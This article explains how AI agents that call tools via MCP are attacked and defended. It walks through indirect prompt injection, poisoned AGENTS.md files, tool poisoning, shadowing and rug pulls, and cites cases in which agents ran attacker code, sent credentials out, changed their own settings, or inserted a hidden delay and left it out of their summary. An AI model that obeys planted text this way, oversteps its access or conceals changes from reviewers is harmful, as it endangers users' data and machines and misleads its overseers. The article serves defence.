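# Securing AI agents where they call tools: poisoned context, destructive actions and leaked credentials

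## How agents call tools and why that is a security problem

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, reads the result and continues until the task ends. The actions are tool calls, structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. The function may give the agent access to a shell on a programmer's laptop, a company database, an email account or a cloud service, so a call can affect people who never see the conversation. Securing tool calls is a new problem, but most of the ideas engineers apply to it date from the 1970s and 1980s, when operators had to isolate the many users of a shared computer from one another.

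An online shop might use an agent to answer customer support tickets. The agent's developers give it standing instructions on tone and refunds, along with three tools: `read_ticket` to read what customers write, `query_database` to look up their orders, and `send_reply` to email them back.

### One turn of the loop

The model produces only text. An ordinary program around it, the host, does everything else. Each turn begins when the host assembles the context, meaning all the text the model reads before its next step. For the support agent that includes the developers' instructions, the ticket, the results of earlier calls and a schema for each tool. A tool schema gives the tool's name, description and parameters. The one for `send_reply` might look like this:

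```json
{
  "name": "send_reply",
  "description": "Email a reply to a customer about a ticket",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticket_id": { "type": "string" },
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["ticket_id", "to", "body"]
  }
}
```

From the description the model works out what the tool is for, and from the parameters what it has to fill in. When a reply seems due, it proposes a call:

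```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_reply",
    "arguments": {
      "ticket_id": "T-4821",
      "to": "dana@example.com",
      "body": "Your order left our warehouse on Monday."
    }
  }
}
```

So far nothing has happened outside the model. The host then reads the request, checks that the tool exists and the arguments have the right types, and passes the request to code that holds the shop's mail credentials. That code sends the email under the shop's name and returns a short result. The host adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins.

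Two features of this turn matter for security. The type check accepts any string in the `to` field, including a stranger's address instead of Dana's, so a well-formed call can still be wrong. Each result also becomes input to the next step, so after `read_ticket` returns, the context contains whatever the customer wrote.

### What MCP standardises and what it leaves open

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaced many of these connectors with one message format. In December 2025, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' release post, Model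 Context Protocol (2026).

MCP defines three roles. The host is the AI application, a client is a connector inside it, and a server is a service that offers tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the tools' schemas, which the host passes to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request like the one above (a real one has more fields, such as the protocol version), and the server runs the function and returns the result. If the function fails, for instance because a date is in the past, the host should pass the error text to the model so it can correct its arguments and try again. Error messages are therefore another kind of outside text that enters the model's context.

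The protocol specifies much less about whether a call should run. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled": the model may find and invoke them automatically. It states that a human should always be able to deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation and only "must" is binding. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. For clients, it only recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive operations, showing the arguments beforehand and keeping a log.

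The maintainers had used stronger wording in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), which states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The same page acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level. This is because the protocol defines only the messages between client and server, which are identical whether the host shows the user an honest confirmation screen or none at all.

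The US National Security Agency reviewed the protocol two months before the current version came out. Its report, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), noted that authorisation was optional, that the core specification did not require credentials to expire or rotate, and that implementers had to define their own audit logs. It also found that many deployments had no authentication. The July revision tightened the authorisation rules and put the tool's name in a message header, where a gateway can read it and refuse the request. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into service, still has to install that gateway and decide what it refuses. Microsoft, which publishes a toolkit for this purpose, had complained in April 2026 that MCP has no built-in point at which code checks a call against a policy before it runs.

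### Instructions and data in the same text

Deployers need such checks because a language model has no firm separation between instructions and data. It reads the context as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Hosts label which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and model developers train models to give those parts different weight. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency that can fail.

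Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and careless programs pasted the text into database queries. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Models have no separate channels for instructions and data. Strict separation also would not suit the support agent, because its job is to act on what customers write. A message such as "Please use my new address from now on" is data to the developers, but it is also a legitimate request.

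Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user, typing text to override the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks in which someone other than the user writes the malicious text, which they named indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in content that the model is likely to retrieve, and these divert the model from its user's task. The attacker can put the instructions in a web page, as text invisible to human readers, and wait for a search to retrieve it, or can send them directly, such as in an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text in such a system to running arbitrary code.

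They demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and applications they built themselves. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it succeeds. They also observed that an attacker might not need to script the details, because a capable model given only a goal can work out the steps. This has become more relevant as models have improved.

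Anyone can open a ticket through the shop's public contact form. Suppose an attacker with no other access submits an ordinary complaint followed by directions for the agent to look up other customers' records and include them in its reply. Once `read_ticket` returns, the agent has poisoned context, which is context containing instructions or false information placed there by an attacker. If the model follows the directions, it proposes a `query_database` call and then a `send_reply` call, both correctly formed. The result is exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place its owner did not authorise. Tool schemas are also text in the context, so a dishonest server operator can plant instructions in a tool's description.

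### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this pattern the "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

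No line of the compiler was wrong when its programmers wrote it. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who had licensed it, and had no means of stating which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is, in general, a program with authority that someone without that authority misleads into using it. (In Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) the term has a narrower meaning, a flaw in proxy servers that handle users' consent.)

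The support agent fits the description because it uses the shop's database and mail credentials while processing text from strangers. It is also easier to mislead than the compiler was, because the user at Tymshare controlled only the file name, while a poisoned ticket can influence which tool the agent calls, in what order, and with what arguments.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it, so that a program cannot name a file under one authority and open it under another. Tool designers can apply part of this idea. If they drop the `to` field from `send_reply` and have the server look up the address of whoever opened the ticket, no text in the context can redirect the reply. But the server must not treat the ticket number alone as permission. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol likewise warn that an identifier a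 model carries from one call to the next is "a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorisation every time.

This change does not stop the attack above, because the attacker opened the ticket and will receive the reply. The remaining problem is what the agent can read.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Answering one ticket requires only one customer's order history. If the database account behind `query_database` can read only that customer's rows and can't write anything, the poisoned ticket can expose only the attacker's own records.

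Deployers often give tools much more access than they need. The NSA described how users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave its tools blanket access to act for them, which meant that malicious or compromised tools could copy material from private repositories into public ones. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends credentials that give access only to what a server's tools need, separate paths for reading and writing, and limits that apply whatever the agent does. It cites GitHub's own agent workflows, in which the MCP server is read-only and a separate job with its own permissions handles the writes.

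An agent that must read private data and write to outsiders needs permission to do both, so no least-privilege configuration can rule out every harmful combination of the two. Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to the programs of 1975. A payroll program has the same job every month, but a general assistant's job changes with each request, so its permissions must either change too or cover everything it might be asked to do. Saltzer and Schroeder had already identified changing permissions as a source of much of the complexity in protection systems.

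Permissions also need something to enforce them. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force that the operating systems of the day could contain the effects of accidents and errors but could not withstand a malicious user, because their designers had never expected one. He saw little chance of adding security to such systems afterwards. This work led to the reference monitor, a mechanism that sits between programs and the resources they request. It must check every request, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify that it works.

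A model following safety instructions in its prompt meets none of these conditions. Nobody can inspect its billions of parameters line by line, and the attacker's text enters the same context as the safety instructions. Microsoft tested this arrangement on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, with written rules as the only safeguard, and reported a violation rate of 26.67% in the adversarial scenarios. The test was small and internal, and Microsoft published it to introduce its toolkit, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but even a much lower rate would be poor for a security boundary.

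A reference monitor fits naturally between the model's proposal and the program that carries it out. There, a policy check (code outside the model that allows, denies or escalates a call by fixed rules) can examine the tool and its arguments. The first condition is easy to break at this point. If the shop's developers guard `send_reply` carefully but later give the agent a shell for an unrelated task, the agent can send email through the shell and bypass the guard.

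### Attack and accident

An agent can also cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. Suppose the shop has two customers called Dana Lee. One asks where her parcel is, and the agent picks the wrong record and sends her the other woman's home address. It makes the same two calls, `query_database` and `send_reply`, that the poisoned ticket would have produced.

The database and the mail server receive only the call, which doesn't show whether the agent was deceived or made a mistake. A control at that point can therefore work against both. The MCP maintainers recommend showing users a tool's inputs to prevent "malicious or accidental" exfiltration, and Saltzer and Schroeder justified least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from "an accident or error". Hardy's analysis applies whether or not the user at Tymshare meant to destroy the billing file. Controls applied before the call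 are more specialised. For example, a filter that looks for planted instructions in tickets would not help in the case of the two Danas.

Attacks call for more protection than mistakes do. If the agent confuses customers once in ten thousand tickets, the shop may decide to apologise and carry on. An attacker who finds a weakness that works once in ten thousand attempts can submit ten thousand tickets, or study the one that worked and repeat it. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore refused to count features that prevent mistakes as security, even in a system with so many of them that any breach was probably deliberate. An instruction to double-check the customer's name is one of these features. It may well protect the second Dana from a mix-up, but an attacker can write a ticket that tries to talk the agent out of following it. A database account restricted to one customer's rows would protect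 her in both cases, provided that the server takes the customer's identity from the ticket system and not from the model.

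## How poisoned content leads an agent to run a malicious script

The shop's support agent has only three narrow tools, so a poisoned ticket can make it misuse a database and a mail account but do little else. Coding agents usually have a shell, a tool that runs any command the user could type. If a stranger's text redirects one of these agents, the agent may run the stranger's program on a developer's computer.

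### Who can write to an agent's context

The channels into an agent's context differ in who can write to them and in how long the text keeps its influence.

| Channel | Who can put text there | How long it has influence |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's operator, and anyone who can post a comment or listing | The current session |
| Emails and tickets | Anyone who knows the address or finds the form | The current session |
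| Repository documentation | The project's maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Whenever an agent consults it |
| Project instruction files | The same people, and any program that can write to the folder | Every session in that folder |
| Software packages | The publisher, anyone who steals the publisher's account, and whoever registers an unclaimed name | As long as the package is installed |
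| Tool results | Whoever controls the data or service behind the tool | The current session |
| Saved memory | The agent itself, drawing on what it has read | Every session that loads the memory |

Tool schemas are one more channel, which the server's operator controls.

Site operators introduced most of the planted text that researchers have found on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) sorted 12,075 injections from a public archive of web pages by who introduced them. Site operators accounted for 80.6%, people who post job adverts and similar listings for 17.6%, and commenters and other users for 1.8%. In the full collection, which also drew on two internet-scanning services, about 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers and source-code comments.

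An email attack can require even less from the victim. In June 2025 researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. According to Hive Security, the victim did not have to open the attacker's email or click on anything. When Copilot processed the mailbox for a routine summary, files from the victim's work accounts were sent to the attacker.

Public input is most dangerous when it can reach a protected system. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI system to sort the issue reports that anyone can file on their project. According to the programmer Simon Willison, an attacker could use an injection in a report to tamper with a cache of files that the project's nightly release job also loaded, and so steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Someone reported the flaw privately, but Cline's makers did not deal with it promptly. An anonymous attacker then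 published a tampered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The sorting system didn't need to hold the publishing credentials for the attack to work, because it shared a cache with the release job, which held them.

### From text to running code

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to get an unfamiliar project running. To do this, it has to read the project's setup notes, which list some commands. The agent treats those commands as part of the setup the developer requested. It proposes a shell call, and the operating system runs the command under the developer's account.

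From then on the program can do whatever the developer can, including reading saved keys, changing files and opening network connections. The agent is again a confused deputy, this time with all the permissions of the developer's account.

An agent can start a script with one tool call, however many actions the script performs. The model's context includes the command and its output, but not the script's code unless the agent opens the file first. Even then, the script may download more code when it runs. Installing a package has the same problem, because the installation can run the publisher's code.

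*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers, who work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, built a public repository in which each file would pass a review, and asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installed the required packages, met an error message that recommended an initialisation step, and carried out that step. A setup script then fetched a value from a record the researchers controlled and executed that value, which gave them an interactive shell under the developer's account. The developer's screen showed two lines, the second reporting that the environment was ready.

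The harmful code was never in the repository, so neither a reviewer nor the agent could have found it there. The text Claude Code read was ordinary. Setup notes normally list commands, many packages don't work until they are configured, and a competent programmer who got the same error message would probably try the fix it suggested. Nothing in the repository contradicted the user's request, so a filter looking for planted instructions would have had little to find. Hall and Engelbrecht note that a code scanner and a network monitor would each detect only a DNS lookup. They published a working attack but no success rate, so their demonstration doesn't show how reliably the method works.

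Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it calls and anything the script fetches. A host can easily display a script, but an attacker can change fetched content between the preview and the run. The preview would be trustworthy only if the host kept a copy of what it fetched and ran that copy. Hall and Engelbrecht also advise developers to treat the setup instructions of unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code. This advice avoids the problem with previews, but developers who follow it lose some of the agent's convenience unless they can run the setup in isolation.

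### Honest documentation that points to unclaimed names

An agent can run a stranger's code even when no attacker wrote the instructions. Many organisations publish an llms.txt file, a summary of their website for AI systems, and coding agents use these files to find technical documentation. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers at an Israeli startup examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these files, of which 120 (about 1.5%), each on a different site, pointed to at least one software package or domain name that nobody had registered.

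Anyone can register such a name and decide what the agent finds there. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists ordinary reasons for the gaps, including copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation that a language model made up.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first call from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. These included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. The records don't include the text that prompted each installation, so they can't show how many agents got the name from an llms.txt file and how many got it elsewhere.

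The researchers' packages were harmless, but others may not be. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026), which quotes the original news report, mentions at least one misconfigured site directing visitors to live malware. The publisher of the documentation can easily fix its side by registering or removing every unclaimed name. An agent's user has a harder job because the instruction comes from the vendor's own site, so the user has to check who owns the package as well as where the text came from.

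Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* reports that 97% of llms.txt files never get read, so most may never reach an agent. The average probably understates the exposure of large software vendors, because agents have more reason to consult their documentation.

### Instruction files and saved memory

A poisoned web page usually stops affecting an agent when the session ends, because the next session starts with an empty context. For the same reason, a coding agent has to rediscover a project's layout and test tools in every session, as KernelTalks' *AGENTS.md Just Turned One. The Evidence on Whether It Works Is Mixed* describes. Developers avoid this by putting the information in an instruction file, which the agent loads at the start. The common format is AGENTS.md, which Codex, Cursor and other agents read. Claude Code has its own file, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md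 when there is no CLAUDE.md, as KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes.

Text that an attacker writes to this file also comes back in each session, and if the file is in a shared repository, it reaches the agents of everyone who works on the project. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that the contents of AGENTS.md survive when the host replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, and that reviewers rarely check these files as closely as build configuration. Criminals also use this persistence on the models they work with themselves. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that the lasting way to get round a commercial model's safeguards is now a configuration file that the agent loads and trusts across sessions.

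Saved memory lasts in a similar way, except that the agent writes it. Some agents keep notes on a user's preferences and earlier work and load them later. If an agent copies a claim from a poisoned page into its notes, it can load that claim again after the page is gone, possibly without any sign that the claim came from a stranger. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) lists persistent memory, terminal access and access to stored credentials among the features that make a coding agent's setup high-risk.

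#### A software library that writes the file

Strangers can't normally edit a project's instruction file, but their code often runs in the same folder. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team, who attack systems to find weaknesses. The team wrote a malicious software library, made a small project depend on it, and gave the project to Codex with the agent's internet access turned off. In the scenario, the developer asked Codex only to change a greeting.

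During the build, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md. Codex followed the new file and inserted a five-minute delay into the program. It also added a code comment asking AI summarisers not to mention the delay, and the summary accompanying the change omitted it.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that it did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since a malicious library can already run its own code. But going through the agent still helps the attacker. The library's code ran in an isolated build environment, while Codex wrote the delay into the project's source, in a change the developer was expecting and with a summary that hid the addition. If a reviewer accepts the change, the delay will run wherever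 the finished program runs.

NVIDIA recommends pinning every dependency to an exact version, limiting which files an agent can write to, and raising an alert when an instruction file changes unexpectedly. The write limit has to cover other programs too, because in this test the library wrote the file and Codex only read it.

#### A file in the downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes how the company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. In October 2026, the company's researchers traced the instruction to a planted AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

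The researchers showed that a web page could have put the text file in the Downloads folder. A page can save a file there without a click and set its name and contents. Operating systems won't run a downloaded program until the user approves it, but they require no such approval for text files, which were harmless as long as only people read them.

*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that when researchers opened Codex in a folder with the planted file and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in for the malware. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions ran the attacker's command in every other project too. Cleaning up after such an attack therefore requires restoring the settings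 as well as deleting the file.

Claude Code was harder to mislead, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. The file presented a settings change as a company's internal gateway. In about half of the attempts, Claude Code made the change, which sent its traffic and the user's login token to a server that an attacker would control. Google's security staff had seen settings with a similar effect five months earlier. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) describe two files, submitted to Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, that routed Claude Code through unfamiliar third-party services. They considered the files suspicious, though the public websites of the one operator they investigated had not been formally detected as malicious.

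The design itself seems flawed, although Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, but Markovic explains that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI could exclude that folder. It could also have Codex check for the marks that Windows and macOS put on files saved by a browser, and ask the user before loading a marked instruction file.

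David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, advises users never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run. But Forever Security's data suggest that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, as KIberblick points out, and its customers may not be typical.

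### How common the attacks are

EchoLeak, NVIDIA's library and the 0DIN repository were demonstrations by researchers. The tampered Cline release and the file on the Forever Security customer's computer came from real attackers, but in the second case the software stopped the agent before any code ran. Falcon Internet describes a larger 2026 campaign, Miasma, in which the group TeamPCP hid agent configuration files in public repositories to collect developers' credentials.

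Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found more malicious files among the submissions to VirusTotal. A configuration file in what looked like a coding challenge led to outside code being downloaded and run, and Google linked the file to a threat actor it was already tracking. Another file was a skill, a reusable set of instructions for an agent, which directed the agent to send the user's keys to an outside address as "maintenance" and not to mention it. No security product had flagged the skill in nearly two months. Most scanners look for known patterns in code, and the skill was written in ordinary sentences. These submissions are evidence that attackers write such files, but they can't be used to estimate how many agents have followed one.

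Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Just 54 templates account for 95% of everything they collected. Many of the injections were not meant to harm an agent's user. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to detect bots, and some 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template is a request for random numbers. In the researchers' own trials, models complied with injections at most 8% of the time.

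These counts probably understate the attacks that matter most here. The search relied on 3,963 stock phrases, such as requests to ignore previous instructions, followed by a check of the matches. The setup notes in the 0DIN repository contain no such phrase. The archive also leaves out emails, tickets and private repositories. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found prompt injections in only a few of 584,107 llms.txt files, but its analysis of the files' contents would not necessarily have caught an instruction written in good faith that names an unregistered package.

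Google's threat researchers also scanned the public web and reached a similar conclusion. Most of what they found was pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results, and few of the injections were sophisticated, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. The number of malicious injections still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents injections on live websites. Some were meant to cause unauthorised transactions or destroy data, as VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports, and one page held 24 separate attempts.

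Check Point Research examines the prompts that reach AI systems, which gives a better idea of how often agents encounter these texts than counting web pages does. It reported that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed in May. It treats length as a sign of indirect injection, because attacks hidden in documents and other content tend to be longer than those typed into a chat. The file that Forever Security found was also long, at 13 kilobytes. But some of the long prompts may have come from users attacking the model directly. Because the figure counts detections, it also includes attempts that the model would have ignored and misses any that looked like ordinary setup notes.

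## Poisoned and altered tool definitions

The tool schemas from every connected server are in the support agent's context from the start, whereas a poisoned ticket enters it only after the agent calls `read_ticket`. The model is supposed to follow much of the text in these schemas. If a description requires a certain date format, an agent that ignores it will make calls that fail. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence the agent, even if the agent never calls the tool it describes.

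Suppose the shop connects its agent to a courier's server that offers one tool, `track_parcel`. If the tool's description also includes an instruction about where to send customer emails, the agent may obey it the next time it uses `send_reply`. This can happen even if the agent never calls `track_parcel`, because the server sends the description in response to the routine request for its list of tools.

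Security researchers distinguish three patterns. In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains hidden instructions. Shadowing is a form of tool poisoning in which those instructions change how the agent uses another tool, as in the courier example. In a rug pull, the operator offers an honest definition, waits for the user to approve it and then changes it.

### The Invariant Labs demonstration

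The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning and shadowing in April 2025, less than five months after MCP came out. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes an experiment that connected Cursor, a coding agent, to a server with a tool that seemed only to add two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents in a spare argument. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor sent the server a private login key and a settings file of the kind that often holds credentials for other MCP servers.

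Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its confirmation screen showed a simplified version of the arguments that left out the key, so the user could not know what they were approving.

In the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a malicious server. The malicious server again offered an addition tool, but this time the tool's description included instructions about how to send email. Cursor then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The log listed only the trusted tool, and the attacker's address appeared only in that tool's arguments.

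Invariant Labs described rug pulls in the same post and compared them to software packages that turn malicious after an update. It recommended showing users the full tool descriptions, using a hash to pin each tool to an approved version, and controlling how data moves between servers. The post includes no success rates.

### How often models follow poisoned definitions

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures success rates for 12 types of attack, some in tool definitions and others in tool results. The benchmark, published at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, runs real tools and checks the outcome directly, for example by looking at whether a sensitive file has changed. The researchers altered legitimate tools to make 405 malicious ones, then combined these with 65 user tasks and six attack goals to produce 2,000 test cases.

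The table gives success rates for two attacks on tool definitions, along with each model's average over all 12 attack types. In the first attack, a tool's description contains an instruction to do something harmful with another tool. In the second, the schema lists a parameter that the tool doesn't need, and the attack succeeds if the agent fills it in.

| Model | Instruction in description | Unneeded parameter | Average, 12 types |
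|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 98.8% | 46.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 93.8% | 52.5% |
| All ten models tested | 20.2% | 76.5% | 40.4% |

In the researchers' example, the unneeded parameter is the name of the language model. Leaking that is much less serious than leaking a login key, so the high rates are less alarming than they look. They still show that agents tend to fill in whatever a schema lists, so a check of definitions has to cover the parameters as well as the description.

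A model that resists instructions in one place may follow them in another. GPT-5 followed instructions in a tool result that impersonated the user in only 0.3% of cases, but followed instructions in a tool description in nearly half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because a model also needs skill with tools to carry out an attack. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this pattern, since it completed the most user tasks under attack (86.4%) and had the highest average attack success rate. But GPT-5 completed almost as many tasks (84.3%) with a below-average attack success rate, so a capable model is not necessarily highly vulnerable. All ten models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark does not test tools that change after approval.

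### Vetting servers

A deployer can restrict agents to servers that someone has reviewed, but the public MCP registry doesn't provide reviews. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. None of their 72,606 version records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the registry what text a server will send to the model, or whether that text has changed. An organisation that keeps its own list of approved servers has to store the definitions itself.

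Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that their description or web address changed but their identifiers didn't. In 370 cases the server had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server. Most of the silent changes may be innocent, since even a reworded description counts. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's automated scan, though only 56% of a sample of the scanner's findings held up when checked by hand.

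Changes are also unevenly spread across servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry for 89 days. In that time, 8.6% of 19,099 servers had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). The 89-day study found that re-checking only the servers that change often misses too many rewritten descriptions. It recommends binding each approval to the exact content and also checking every server at regular intervals.

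### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a text, is an easy way to tie an approval to that exact text. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text with that hash.

When the shop approves `track_parcel`, its host takes the complete definition and puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces. It then calculates the hash and stores it with a copy of the definition:

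```json
{"description":"Find out where a parcel is","inputSchema":{"properties":{"parcel_id":{"type":"string"}},"required":["parcel_id"],"type":"object"},"name":"track_parcel"}
```

Each time the host fetches the definition again, it repeats the calculation before the model sees the text. If the hashes match, the tool is available as usual. If they differ, the host withholds the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new definitions. With shortened, made-up hashes, the comparison might go like this:

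| When | What the courier's server does | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Sends the definition above | `3fa9…` | The host stores the hash |
| Next day | Sends the same fields in a different order | `3fa9…` | The tool is available |
| Week 2 | Adds an instruction about customer emails | `b27c…` | The host asks for fresh approval |
| Week 3 | Restores the old definition, but starts passing parcel numbers to a data broker | `3fa9…` | The tool is available |

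The comparison catches the rug pull in week 2 however persuasive the new text is, because no model has to judge it. It misses the change in week 3, which affects only the server's code. It also misses a description that was already poisoned when the shop approved it, so someone still has to read the first version carefully. Microsoft's toolkit can help by scanning definitions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate well-known tools before the agent sees them.

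The host should compare hashes every time it fetches the list, because a server can change its tools during a long session. The current Model Context Protocol lets clients reuse a list for a period that the server sets (five minutes in the specification's example). A host can't rely on the server to announce changes, since a dishonest operator can leave out the notification. Hashing each tool separately is better than hashing the whole list, because the protocol allows the list to vary with the caller's permissions, so a hash of the whole list could differ between users.

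#### Fresh approval

Honest developers change their tools often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and late versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. Every modification would trigger an approval request, and a user who sees many requests for harmless changes may stop reading them. An organisation can reduce the burden by having one administrator review each change for everyone. That review will be quicker if the host highlights the changed words, especially any new parameters.

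#### Signatures

A publisher can also sign a definition with a private key, so that a host with the matching public key can verify who published it. *ETDI* (2025) proposes signed definitions as a defence against rug pulls and tools that impersonate others. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing both definitions and individual messages. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

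A signature would expose a stranger who tampered with the courier's definition or imitated its server, but not a rug pull by the courier, which can sign the poisoned definition with its own key. Hosts that verify signatures should therefore still compare hashes and ask for approval when a definition changes. Skipping approval for signed updates would save time, but the shop would then depend on the courier staying honest and keeping its key secure.

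### When only the behaviour changes

The gap in week 3 of the example also occurs in real tools. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. They pinned the version of every server, but seven tools still began to give different responses. This doesn't mean anyone tampered with them, since a tool that fetches information from an outside service, for example, can change its answers without any change to its own code.

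ProbeID extends pinning from a tool's definition to its responses. When a deployer approves a tool, ProbeID records the tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID repeats a secret random selection of these tests and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. In one experiment, altered tools corrupted 15 of an agent's 16 tasks without this check and nine with it. The agent's task success rate was the same in both cases, so a deployer who watched only that rate would not have noticed the corruption.

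The remaining failures are partly due to gaps in test coverage. Two of the altered tools behaved normally on every test input, so they always passed. Chen and colleagues also note that their method can't detect a tool that copies private data elsewhere while giving its usual responses, so the courier's server would pass. Testing is awkward for tools that act on the world, because a trial run of `send_reply` would email someone.

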